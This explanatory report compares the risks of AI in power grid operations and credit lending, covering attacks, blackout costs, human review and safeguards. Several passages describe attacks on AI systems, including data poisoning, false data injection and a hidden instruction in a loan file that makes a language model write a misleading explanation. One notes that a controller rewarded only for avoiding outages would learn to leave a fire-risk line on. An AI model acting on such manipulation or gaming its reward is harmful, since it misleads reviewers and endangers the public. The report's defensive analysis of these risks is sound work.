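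In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reported that the attackers had also hit a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. They reached it from a wind farm through a private mobile network that both sites used to communicate with a grid company. They stopped and password-locked the controllers of a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff began restoring the equipment within about half an hour, while the attackers were still in the network. No customers lost heat or electricity.

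A Polish minister said the attacks disclosed in January had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. But CERT Polska concluded in its technical account that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. Losing the large plant's heat during a freezing week could still have been dangerous.

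AI's only known role in the Polish attack was small. A language model probably wrote much of a script that the attackers used to destroy files at a manufacturing company. One function overwrote only part of each file, apparently to save time, but its code was so inefficient that overwriting whole files would have been faster. The attackers got into the energy sites through weak passwords and poor network settings, and the malware found there was a different program.

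Staff at the smaller plant first blamed the stoppage on a contractor's mistake, because maintenance was under way. CERT Polska investigated only because it knew about the other attacks, and took more than three months to work out what had happened. A utility could similarly misread an AI failure, for example by blaming a bad forecast on unusual weather. The absence of AI from official blackout reports is therefore only modest evidence that AI has done no harm, especially since operators have so far given it little direct control.

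### Lives and money

The Task Force puts the total US cost of the 2003 blackout at $4 billion to $10 billion. In Canada, people worked 18.9 million fewer hours, and Ontario's factories shipped C$2.3 billion less. Those figures don't include deaths. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated in 2012 that about 90 more people than usual died in New York City during the blackout, counting deaths from illness as well as accidents.

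Longer outages in severe weather can be much deadlier. In February 2021, extreme cold disabled power stations and gas supplies in Texas, and ERCOT ordered utilities to disconnect customers to prevent a total collapse of the grid. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days. The state health department linked 246 deaths to the storm, about two-thirds of them from exposure to cold. BuzzFeed News estimated that the storm killed about 700 people, by comparing total deaths with the number expected at that time of year.

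Both Texas figures include deaths that the power cuts didn't cause, such as those from road accidents during the storm. The official count can also miss people, such as someone with heart disease whose doctor didn't connect the death with a cold house. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the storm's economic cost at $80 billion to $130 billion, which includes damage that would have occurred even if the power had stayed on.

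The best-known estimate of the harm from a cyberattack comes from *Business Blackout*, a scenario that the insurance market Lloyd's published with the University of Cambridge in 2015. In the scenario, malware takes control of 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and damages them. The blackout affects 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC. Power returns within a day in some areas but takes weeks in others. The estimated loss to the US economy is $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most severe version.

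The $243 billion estimate is at least 24 times the US cost of the 2003 blackout, though fewer than twice as many people lose power in the scenario. Inflation and the inclusion of several years of economic effects explain part of the gap. Most of the rest comes from the assumption that the attackers destroy generators. Replacing a generator takes far longer than closing a breaker. Protective relays normally disconnect a generator before it is badly damaged, so the attackers would have to defeat those too. Lloyd's described the scenario as improbable but technologically possible.

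Spain's main employers' association, CEOE, estimated that the 2025 blackout, which left most equipment intact, cost the Spanish economy about €1.6 billion. A blackout caused by an AI scheduling error would probably cost closer to this amount than to the losses in the Lloyd's scenario, if the relays worked and engineers could restart the grid within a day.

### Which uses of AI could do the most harm?

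Blackout reports can't be used to rank the risks of AI uses that operators haven't yet adopted. In September 2025, Stewart and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory tried to rank them by judgment. They considered how 11 uses of AI on the grid, from forecasting to market bidding, could go wrong under ten kinds of attack, such as input manipulation, data poisoning and tampering with a model's internal numbers.

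Stewart and colleagues rated the consequences on a colour scale from green to red, using nine criteria that included the size and length of an outage, danger to life, damage to equipment, cost, loss of private data, and how hard it would be for staff to understand what the system was doing. They also considered whether the AI is available, accurate and fast enough. For example, if software that locates faults goes down, engineers can probably do the work by hand, but if it gives the wrong location, a crew may dig up the wrong stretch of cable.

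Autonomous grid control received the worst rating. In one example, false frequency readings cause a controller to split a healthy grid or reconnect parts that should stay separate. In another, which requires no attacker, operators repeatedly correct the controller to make it react less to brief disturbances, and it gradually learns to respond too weakly to real ones.

Stewart and colleagues also rated the consequences of not adopting AI for some uses, on the same criteria.

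| Use of AI | Consequence if it fails or is attacked | Consequence of not adopting it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |
| Finding faults | Moderate to high | High |
| Predicting equipment failures | Lowest | Low |

By these ratings, the strongest case for AI is in finding faults. Without it, crews may take longer to restore power and to find dangerous conditions such as a fallen line in dry grass. A failure of autonomous control would be worse than not using it. Stewart and colleagues argue that not using it will still become more harmful, because the grid is becoming too complex for people to manage alone.

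That argument mainly compares AI with human work, but in an emergency the usual alternative to an AI controller is a relay with fixed settings, which reacts faster than any person. Not adopting AI would probably seem less harmful if the comparison were with better relays.

The ratings also leave out how likely each failure is. To compare a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, a utility would need to multiply each consequence by its probability, and nobody has good figures for the probability of attacks on AI controllers. Stewart and colleagues warn that the same use could be rated moderate at one utility and high at another, depending on how much the utility relies on it. In the analysis's appendix, the harms listed under cybersecurity operations concern thermostats and household demand, and seem to belong to a different row.

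Still, the top rating for autonomous control makes sense, because nobody has time to correct a controller that acts within a second. Stewart and colleagues also warn that many AI systems could destabilise the grid's frequency or voltage by responding to the same event in the same way. They cite a RAND study which found that operators' decisions can conflict when only some of them have AI assistance.

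### Costs without a blackout

Most AI errors on the grid will probably cost money without causing outages. For example, an overcautious forecasting model might lead an operator to keep 500 megawatts of unnecessary reserves available all year. If reserves cost $10 per megawatt per hour, the waste comes to $43.8 million. Because nobody loses power, customers have no reason to suspect that they are paying for the model's errors.

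Errors can also distort prices, and the faulty data in ERCOT's market could do so undetected for more than six months. If an error raised the price by $2 per megawatt-hour for six months on a grid with an average demand of 30 gigawatts, customers paying the market price for all their power would overpay by about $263 million. Most of that money would go to the owners of power stations, who would have little reason to complain. An attacker could cause a similar error deliberately. Stewart and colleagues also note that someone who stole a utility's forecasting model could use it to trade against the utility.

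Equipment damage can take even longer to show. A maintenance model that receives false temperature readings may send a crew to replace a healthy transformer, wasting a part and a few days' work. It may also miss an overheating transformer, which can then be destroyed. A large transformer takes two years or more to replace, and the grid has less spare capacity in the meantime. Stewart and colleagues still give predictive maintenance their lowest rating, presumably because staff usually have time to inspect equipment before it fails.

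Leaving the power on can also be the wrong decision. In California, utilities sometimes cut power in dry, windy weather so that damaged lines don't start wildfires. An AI system that wrongly predicts dangerous winds may cause thousands of homes to lose power unnecessarily, while one that wrongly predicts calm weather may leave on a line that starts a deadly fire. Stewart and colleagues argue that designers should make the system favor the temporary outage. A controller rewarded only for avoiding outages would learn to leave the line on.

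## Do human reviewers catch bad outputs?

Human reviewers catch some bad outputs, but in experiments they also accept many wrong ones and overturn some that were right. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Loan officers improve some decisions, mostly when they have information about the borrower that the model lacks. There is very little published evidence on grid operators.

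A careful reviewer can still make a good model's results worse. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer catches 14 of the 20 but also overturns 3% of the 980 correct decisions, or about 29. The number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to 35. If *e* is the model's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct decisions the reviewer overturns, review reduces the number of errors only when

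*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*

In this example, *f* would have to be below 1.4%. The more accurate the model, the harder it is for a reviewer to help. But a grid operator who needlessly postpones a repair does far less harm than one who approves an outage that blacks out a city, so it can make sense to overrule the software often.

### Volunteers with a loan model

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 732 people recruited online to estimate the chance of default on real Lending Club loans. Each person judged 40 loans in steps of 10 percentage points. Some saw only the details of the loan and borrower, while others also saw the estimate of a gradient-boosted model. Each answer earned a score of

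1 − (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the estimated chance of default and *o* is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. An estimate of 30% scores 0.91 if the borrower repays and 0.51 if the borrower defaults.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| Loan details only | 0.757 |
| Details and the model's estimate | 0.802 |
| The same, plus the true outcome after each answer | 0.779 |
| Details first, then the model's estimate after a first answer | 0.813 |
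| (The model alone) | 0.823 |

People predicted loan defaults better when they saw the model's estimate, but still worse than the model alone. About 26% of the loans defaulted, so someone who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.806, slightly more than the average participant who saw the estimate from the start. People did best when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the model's. They did worse when shown the true outcomes, apparently because many then answered 0% or 100%.

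Participants also couldn't tell how accurate the model's advice was. Each saw a different set of loans, so the model performed better for some people than for others, but those who rated it as more accurate had not seen it do better. In two of the five groups that saw the model's estimates, they had seen it do worse. The participants were members of the public with small bonuses at stake, and loan officers who have worked with a model for years might judge its accuracy more reliably.

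He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested whether explanations help. For each of ten loan applicants, 306 participants decided whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw an AI recommendation and could change their decision. The AI was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the recommendation. The other groups could also explore the reasons for it through a dashboard of charts, one of two scripted chatbots, or a chatbot based on a language model.

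| Help with the recommendation | Final accuracy | Agreed with the AI | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 74% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% |
| Scripted chatbot | 67% | 89% | 23% |
| Scripted chatbot that asked about the user's own reasons | 64% | 85% | 26% |
| Language-model chatbot | 63% | 89% | 11% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but the last column shows a large change. With the language-model chatbot, people who had started with the right answer nearly always gave it up when the AI disagreed. The chatbot group also spent the longest on the task, an average of 62 minutes, compared with 22 for the group with no explanations. The AI was wrong about only three applicants in ten, so each person's figure in the last column is based on very few decisions.

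Other experiments with language models had mixed results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted strangers' incomes or students' grades with an AI's help. Written explanations made them follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding a language model's analysis didn't significantly change accuracy or reliance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, but people accepted fewer when an explanation was visibly inconsistent.

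The best result for explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used logic questions from the US law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer recovered from 27.5% of its mistakes, and those who also saw a language model's explanation recovered from 47.5%. Their accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%.

The type of task may explain the difference. Everything needed to solve a logic question is on the page, so a reader can find the flaw in a bad explanation. Whether an applicant will repay a loan depends partly on facts that aren't in the file, and a fluent explanation of a wrong prediction may contain nothing the reader can check. Even on the logic questions, people accepted more than half of the AI's mistakes.

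### Loan officers and what they know

Loan analysts can learn things about an applicant that a model has no data on. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, gives the examples of an applicant whose income has changed because of parental benefits and one who could offer property as collateral. An analyst who knows this can approve a loan that the software would refuse.

In *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta tested the value of such knowledge at 428 companies that sold goods to other businesses on credit. The companies subscribed to a service whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. In November 2018, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the companies an on-screen slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, and told them to use their "expertise and private information".

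Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among the slider group's customers than among the others'. The improvement came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts, presumably because the model had little data on them. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones that used social media. Payment got worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. But the slider group's sales orders rose, so these lenders may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business.

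Some companies without the slider could also depart from the recommendations, so the experiment compares more human discretion with less, rather than human decisions with fully automated ones. Costello sat on the scoring company's advisory board.

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026), Chen, Cheng and colleagues studied 18,490 small-business loans that 24 officers at a Chinese lender approved in 2024. An AI model used more than 20,000 variables to recommend an amount, interest rate and term. An officer then met the applicant online for about half an hour and made the final decision. The loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan each, and would have earned an estimated 12,109 if the lender had followed the AI. But by the same estimate, the officers' decisions made about 43% of the loans less profitable.

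Officers added more value when their notes mentioned, for example, the prospects of the business or support from the borrower's family. They added less when the borrower came from their hometown, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and when they worked at peak hours or around national holidays. Midway through the year, the lender began to judge officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, personal ties and approval targets harmed officers' decisions less, but fatigue harmed them more.

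The gain in profit is weak evidence that the officers caught bad recommendations. They approved credit lines about 27% larger than the AI suggested, at lower interest rates, and earned about 9% more profit. The profit estimate assumes each borrower would have been equally likely to default on the AI's terms. Very few borrowers failed to repay their principal, so Chen and colleagues couldn't test whether the officers prevented defaults.

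*Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriters, with a 6.8% lower default rate. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did much worse on risky and complicated ones. Lenders tend to send those cases to people, as some of the banks in the ECB's workshops did. This makes sense for a complicated application only if the person can find out information the model doesn't have. If the application is complicated only because there are many numbers to weigh, the model will probably do better.

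In a field experiment reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications better together than either did alone. Evaluators were more likely to overrule the algorithm correctly when it seemed to contradict itself, for example by recommending refusal while listing steady income and a clean payment record among its main factors. Lu told ASU News, in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), that the gains came from correcting a fairly small number of mistakes, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons made their disagreements more accurate, but not much more frequent. They approved some good applicants whom the algorithm would have refused, without approving significantly more bad ones.

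This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that explanations made people give up correct answers. But the evaluators in the field experiment worked with real applications, and a list of factors that clashes with the recommendation is easier to question than a chatbot's fluent explanation. Lu and Zhang also found in *1 + 1 > 2?* that evaluators at an Asian microloan company did better with explanations when they had a lot of information about the applicant. They could then compare the machine's reasons with the rest of the file.

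Discrimination is harder for a reviewer to spot. In a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's advice. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the professionals were just as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A reviewer who sees one woman's rejected application can't tell whether the model would have approved a man with the same finances. Finding out requires comparing many decisions or changing the applicant's sex and running the model again.

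### Control rooms

Published experiments that give working grid operators wrong AI advice are hard to find. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) leaves the final decision to the operator, but its trial tested whether a language model could match equipment names in two databases, not whether operators would notice a mistake. Choi and colleagues also note that operators have to know the North American reliability standards, which run to 1,926 pages, and thousands more pages of regional and company procedures.

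In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Kroposki describes floods of 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, and says operators need help most in an emergency. That is also when they have the least time to check it.

The closest evidence comes from simulations of other control tasks. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched the engines. The volunteers noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People who only had to watch the system did much better. Busy operators may therefore stop checking an AI tool that has worked well for months.

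People may not look at the right information even when it is on their screen. In a 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight. All of them had correct gauges, and some also had a computer aid that announced important events. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded 59% of the time, while students without an aid responded to 97% of the same events.

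Practice with failures can help reviewers. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested 24 people on a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. The participants generally checked too few readings to confirm a diagnosis, but those who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked more. Grid operators hold certificates, train on simulators and work in teams, so they may do better than these volunteers, though how much better is unknown.

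Operators may also lose the skill they need to check the software. Casner and colleagues tested this in 2014 with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. With the automation off, the pilots could still fly well by hand, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, Budzyń and colleagues found that doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. Other changes at the clinics might explain some of the fall.

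If the same thing happens on the grid, operators who rarely predict for themselves where power will flow after a line fails may not notice when the AI predicts it wrong. In lending, new loan officers may never learn what a normal application looks like if software handles all the ordinary ones and they see only the unusual ones.

### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need time to catch a bad output, and the two sectors differ most in how much time they have. A loan can usually wait a few days while an officer calls the applicant's employer. An operator deciding whether to switch a line may have minutes, enough to run a power-flow calculation but perhaps not to check the data it uses. In an emergency there may be no time, because a grid's frequency can fall dangerously low within two seconds. People can test and approve an emergency controller beforehand, but they can't review each action before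 the controller takes it.

Reviewers also need enough time for each case. If checking a loan file properly takes 15 minutes, one officer can check 32 in an eight-hour day. An officer who gets 200 has less than two and a half minutes for each and will probably approve most of what the software recommends. Reviewing only half the files could catch more errors than rushing through all of them, provided that half includes the decisions most likely to be wrong.

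Reviewers also do better when they have independent information. Green and Chen's participants did best when they formed their own view first, and the companies with the slider did better where they had information the model lacked. A reviewer who sees only the model's summary has little to compare it with. California's outage reviewers face this risk because they start from an analysis by AI agents.

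Finally, the reviewer must be free to disagree. Before Costello and colleagues introduced the slider, some of the companies had to follow the recommended limits, and others needed a senior manager's approval to exceed them. An officer who has to justify every override in writing, but never an agreement, has a reason to agree with the recommendation. But an officer who is free to override and is paid by the number of loans approved may use that freedom to approve bad ones.

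### When an attacker designs the output

A reviewer can catch a software mistake by comparing the output with the source data, but this check may fail if an attacker has falsified that data. Suppose a lender's software reads a $2,000 payslip as $6,000. A loan officer who looks at the payslip will see the error. But if the applicant has forged the payslip to show $6,000, the comparison will seem to confirm the false figure. Similarly, false data injection on the grid can make the operator's screens show the same false information that misled the software.

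Attackers can also aim for decisions that nobody reviews in time, such as the automatic approvals in BGL BNP Paribas's overdraft system. Where staff do review approvals, an attacker can keep trying. If a reviewer catches 70% of forged applications, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of five gets through is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

The lender can lower that chance by linking applications that share a phone number or a document template, which a reviewer who sees one file at a time can't do.

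An attacker may be able to influence the explanation the reviewer reads. Marusich and colleagues cite research by Danry and others in which deliberately misleading AI explanations could persuade people more than accurate ones. An attacker could hide an instruction in a loan file telling a language model to write a misleading explanation. False alarms can also wear reviewers down. False data caused many false alarms in Ren and colleagues' simulations, and an operator who saw that many might start to ignore alarms.

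The lending experiments described here tested reviewers on ordinary model errors, so they probably overstate how many of an attacker's manipulated outputs a reviewer would catch. A reviewer's best chance of catching one is to check it against a source the attacker hasn't reached. A loan officer can phone an employer on a number that didn't come from the application, and a grid operator can call the crew at a substation to ask whether a line is really in service. The operator also has to believe the answer. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators discounted a neighbouring utility's warning.

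## What limits the damage when an AI system is wrong?

Some safeguards still work when an AI system is wrong and its human reviewer has missed the error. On the grid, they block a bad command or limit the damage it can do to equipment. In lending, they mostly limit how much the lender pays out before it notices the error. All of them have gaps, and most take time, cost money or lose the lender some honest customers.

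Much of the advice on grid safeguards comes from two sources. Stewart and colleagues list engineering controls for utilities. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, covers AI in the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. Utilities don't have to follow either source, and neither reports tests of how well the controls work.

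### Blocking a bad command

A protective relay works from its own measurements, not the AI's output, so a poisoned model can't stop it from acting. The relay loses this independence if the AI can change its settings. It also protects equipment rather than the customers' supply, so it may disconnect more customers than necessary or continue a cascading failure.

Operators can also put hard limits on commands, using separate software that the AI can't alter. The software mistake that starts 100,000 home chargers at once would add 700 megawatts of demand. If each charger first waits a random time of up to 30 minutes, demand rises by only about 23 megawatts a minute, and power stations have time to respond. Drivers lose up to half an hour of charging. The delay doesn't stop the software from scheduling charging at the wrong hour, though, so the full 700 megawatts could still be added at the evening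 peak.

Limits have to cover totals as well as single commands. A controller that is allowed to disconnect 20 megawatts of customers at a time can disconnect 200 in ten steps. The operator could cap the total at 60 megawatts an hour, but that would block the right response in an emergency that required disconnecting 200.

A physical simulation, such as PNNL's proposed power-flow check, can catch a command that is dangerous even though it is within every limit, unless the simulation uses false data or tests for the wrong kind of failure. Simulation also takes time. If each simulated failure takes a twentieth of a second, testing 1,000 of them takes 50 seconds on one processor, or one second on 50 processors. Either is fast enough for a maintenance request, but an emergency controller may have to act sooner.

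Separate networks protect against an intruder who breaks into the AI system or its supplier. CISA recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. An intruder could then corrupt the AI's advice but couldn't use the connection to open breakers. False readings from the control network would still reach the AI, and an operator might still act on bad advice.

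A one-way connection also rules out direct control, because the AI can't send commands back. Stewart and colleagues suggest using public cloud services for low-consequence tasks and, for fast control, running the AI on devices close to the equipment. If a battery has to respond within one second but its data takes five seconds to pass through a distant computer, the design won't work even if the model is perfect.

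CISA is stricter about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. It also advises operators to limit AI control without a human in the loop.

### Falling back to something simpler

Stewart and colleagues recommend that every AI system on the grid have an off-switch that lets operators take over smoothly. They also recommend an automatic safe mode that hands control to people or to cautious fixed rules when the AI's outputs leave their expected range or the model reports low confidence. They compare this to an aircraft's autopilot handing control back to the pilots.

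Safe mode can fail to start during an attack, because a manipulated input can make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. An attacker might also trigger safe mode on purpose by sending nonsense data at a busy moment. An automatic handover gives control to people when conditions are hardest, and they may not have practiced for months.

Some utilities use "watchdog" programs that monitor the AI's incoming data and how long the AI takes to process it. A watchdog might have detected in 2003 that FirstEnergy's alarm software had stalled. But suppose a watchdog checks an AI system every five minutes and raises a false alarm on 1% of checks. If each alarm triggers safe mode, the AI will be interrupted about three times a day, even if real attacks come years apart. CISA tells operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems they expect.

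A backup should work differently from the system it replaces. FirstEnergy's backup server took over the same stalled software and then failed too. A utility could instead keep its old fixed-rule controls as a backup, or use a second model of a different design. Maintaining either uses up some of the savings from AI. Staff also need to practice working without the AI and checking its outputs against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading. CISA advises buyers of products with built-in AI to secure the right to turn the AI features off.

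Before an AI system controls anything, the utility can run it for months in "shadow mode", where staff compare its recommendations with what operators did but nobody acts on them. Stewart and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a system could move to automatic control once 99% of its recommendations are correct. For a controller that decides every five minutes, that would still mean about three wrong decisions a day, so the utility also needs to know how harmful the wrong ones are. A few quiet months may include no attack or severe storm, in which case the trial won't show how the system handles them.

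### A trained model as the safeguard

AI can also be used to limit the damage from an attack. Tackett, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids*, trained a model to choose which customers to disconnect during an instability attack. In this kind of attack, an intruder makes one part of the grid respond to readings from another, so that a small disturbance feeds back on itself and grows. Disconnecting the right customers can stop this feedback.

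Disconnecting the wrong customers can make an attack worse. In one pair of simulations, cutting off the customers at the same bus (a connection point in the grid) stopped one attack and strengthened another. A fixed list of whom to disconnect first would therefore help against some attacks and strengthen others.

The proposed defence starts with an alarm that uses an existing mathematical method to check for growing oscillations. The model then uses ten seconds of measurements from across the grid to estimate, for each group of customers, whether disconnecting it would restore stability. Tackett and colleagues tested the model on 2,561 simulated cases on a standard 14-bus grid. The counts below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

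| Model's judgment | Disconnection would have worked | Disconnection would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 407 | 21 |
| Unsafe | 192 | 1,941 |

About 95% of the disconnections that the model judged safe would have worked, compared with 23% of all those tested. However, the model also rejected about a third of the disconnections that would have worked. The researchers chose this balance because making a harmful disconnection is worse than missing one that would have worked.

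For some attacks, no single disconnection worked. The researchers didn't test the model with false sensor readings, so the results don't show whether it would work if the attacker falsified those too. The model needs frequent measurements from the whole grid, which control-room systems typically don't collect fast enough. Problems with the simulator excluded about half of the possible combinations of attack and disconnection. All the researchers are affiliated with the company whose software they used. A utility that adopted such a model would still need its relays, since a grid's frequency can fall dangerously low well before ten seconds of data are available.

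### Limiting a lender's losses

A lender can limit its losses by capping the size of the loans that software approves alone, though it has no equivalent of a power grid's protective relay. In the earlier example, a manipulated $10,000 loan has an expected loss of $4,560. A $2,000 cap on automatic loans reduces that to $912. Staff must approve larger loans, which takes longer and costs more.

A fraudster can respond by taking more small loans, so the lender also needs to cap the number of automatic approvals. Suppose software normally approves 100 honest loans a day, and a fraud ring starts getting another 200 past it. Without a cap, the ring costs the lender about $182,000 a day. With a cap of 120 a day, and if honest and forged applications arrive evenly mixed, 80 forged ones get through and cost about $73,000. The cap also makes 60 honest applicants wait for a person to review their applications.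 It may be more useful as a warning, because the lender reaches it on the first day and can investigate, although a ring that sends only five applications a day would never trigger it.

Checking income and identity at the source stops many forgeries. It doesn't stop someone with a real income who never intends to repay, and it doesn't correct a model that misjudges true information. It can also fail honest applicants, such as those who have just changed jobs. Suppose 10,000 applicants for $10,000 loans include 200 with forged documents, and the check catches 90% of the forgeries but also fails 3% of the honest applicants. The lender avoids expected losses of about $821,000. If it refuses everyone who fails the check, it also turns away 294 honest applicants and gives up about $247,000 in profit. Having staff review all 474 applicants who fail instead, at $40 each, would cost about $19,000.

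A second model of a different kind can catch an application designed to exploit a weakness in the first model. For example, a lender that uses gradient-boosted trees could also run a logistic regression and have staff review any application on which the two disagree sharply. If they disagree on 8% of 10,000 applications, staff review 800, which costs $32,000 at $40 per review. The second model is little help against a forged payslip, because both models receive the same false income.

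Random audits can find problems that no model was built to detect. If 2% of automatic loans are manipulated, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If auditors recognise only half of the manipulated loans they see, the chance of finding one falls to 78%. Rare errors require much larger samples. Wells Fargo's escrow error caused one wrongful refusal for every 417 affected accounts, so an auditor would have had to check about 1,250 affected accounts for a 95% chance of including a wrongful refusal.

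Auditing approvals doesn't reveal which applicants the model wrongly refused, but a lender can approve a small random sample of refused applicants and see whether they repay. If 20% of them default, as the model predicted, 200 loans of $10,000 will cost the lender about $48,000. If only 10% default, the lender has found a group of customers it was wrongly turning away.

Missed first payments can reveal fraud much sooner than defaults do. The lender in the earlier example makes 2,500 loans a quarter, or about 833 a month, and at first 2% of them, about 17 a month, are manipulated. If the first payment is missed on 1% of honest loans and 60% of manipulated ones, the lender sees about 18 missed payments from the first month's loans instead of the usual eight. It could then stop the fraud after about 33 manipulated loans, compared with 750 when it waited a year for defaults. A fraudster can avoid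 this check by making payments for several months before disappearing.

A lender that suspects a problem has to be able to pause the software. If this lender stopped lending entirely and all its applicants went elsewhere, it would lose about $23,000 in expected profit a day. An older scorecard or a few trained loan officers could keep some lending going. Reversing decisions is harder. A lender can cancel an approval before it pays out, or withdraw the unused part of a credit limit, but it can't easily recover money from someone who has disappeared. Holding each payment for a day would allow time for checks, but borrowers who need the money at once would have to wait.

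### Reconstructing a decision

A lender or utility has to know which past decisions were wrong before it can correct them. That requires a log of what the AI received, what it produced, when, and which version was running. CISA recommends logging the AI under its own identity, not one shared with people or other machines. If an AI agent uses an engineer's account, an investigator can't tell which of them changed a setting.

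Running an AI system again later may not reproduce its original output. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) explains that a system's behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies as well as on the model, which may itself give different answers to the same input. The log therefore has to contain the original output. A lender also needs a copy of the credit-bureau data from the day of the decision, because the bureau's file keeps changing.

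Most utilities may lack such records, according to the expert who spoke to Wilden in October 2026, though that was an opinion. The security company Netwrix studied a related problem in a survey of 1,889 organisations in 60 industries. About three-quarters weren't fully overseeing what AI accounts did in their systems, Utility Dive reported. Netwrix sells software for managing such accounts, so it has an interest in the finding.

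In lending, the records may be spread among the bank, a credit bureau and a software vendor. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. A lender can reduce this problem with a contract that requires the vendor to keep the records and hand them over on request.

After a mistake is found, a log can show which other decisions used the same document template or faulty meter. It doesn't prevent the first mistake, and it records a forged income as if it were real. Intruders may try to erase the log, as they erased files in Ukraine, so lenders and grid operators should keep a copy where intruders can't reach it. The log is also worth stealing because it contains applicants' finances or detailed grid measurements that could help someone plan an attack.

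### How soon can each sector undo a mistake?

*AI for the Grid*, from the US think tank CSIS, describes how grid operators manage the grid's condition continuously. Lenders have no comparable measurement of whether their decisions are right. The times below are rough and based on the cases and examples above.

| Bad decision | When it shows | How far it can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Loan to a fraudster | One or two months if the first payment is missed, otherwise up to a year or more | New loans can stop within a day, but the money may be gone |
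| Wrongful refusal | Possibly never | The lender can reconsider, but a lost home or job may not come back |
| Demand forecast that is too low | Usually within hours | Operators can call on reserves, at a cost |
| Unsafe maintenance approval | Possibly not until another line fails | A crew may be able to restore the line if someone notices in time |
| Wrong command to a battery | Within seconds | A new command can reverse it if the grid is still stable |
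| Command that starts a cascading failure | Within seconds or minutes | Restoring power took 12 to 15½ hours in Portugal and Spain |

On a power grid, the most valuable safeguards block or limit a command before it takes effect, because an operator may see a mistake at once and still have no time to correct it. A lender usually has time to correct a mistake but may not know about it, so the cheapest improvement may be to look for mistakes among the applications it refused.

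## What does the law require, and who answers for the harm?

The law usually holds the lender or the utility responsible for what its software does, whoever built it. Few rules deal specifically with AI. The European Union has written some for both sectors, but they won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. US lenders must follow credit laws that predate modern AI, and regulators have issued new AI guidance that they can't enforce. US grid operators must follow cybersecurity rules that address intrusions much better than misleading inputs to a model.

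### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its main requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software that assesses people's creditworthiness or serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity.

Both categories have gaps. The first covers people but not companies, so a model that scores business loans is outside it. Fraud detection is exempt, although a false fraud alarm can freeze someone's account for weeks. For grids, the Act's preamble describes safety components as parts that directly protect people or equipment but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. An emergency controller that disconnects customers to restore the voltage would probably qualify, while battery-trading software probably wouldn't. A demand forecast is harder to classify because it doesn't directly protect anything, but a bad one can leave a city short of power. The European Commission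 has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system has to give it an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes defences against data poisoning, input manipulation and attacks on confidentiality. A hidden instruction fits the Act's description of inputs designed to make a model err, although the Act doesn't name prompt injection.

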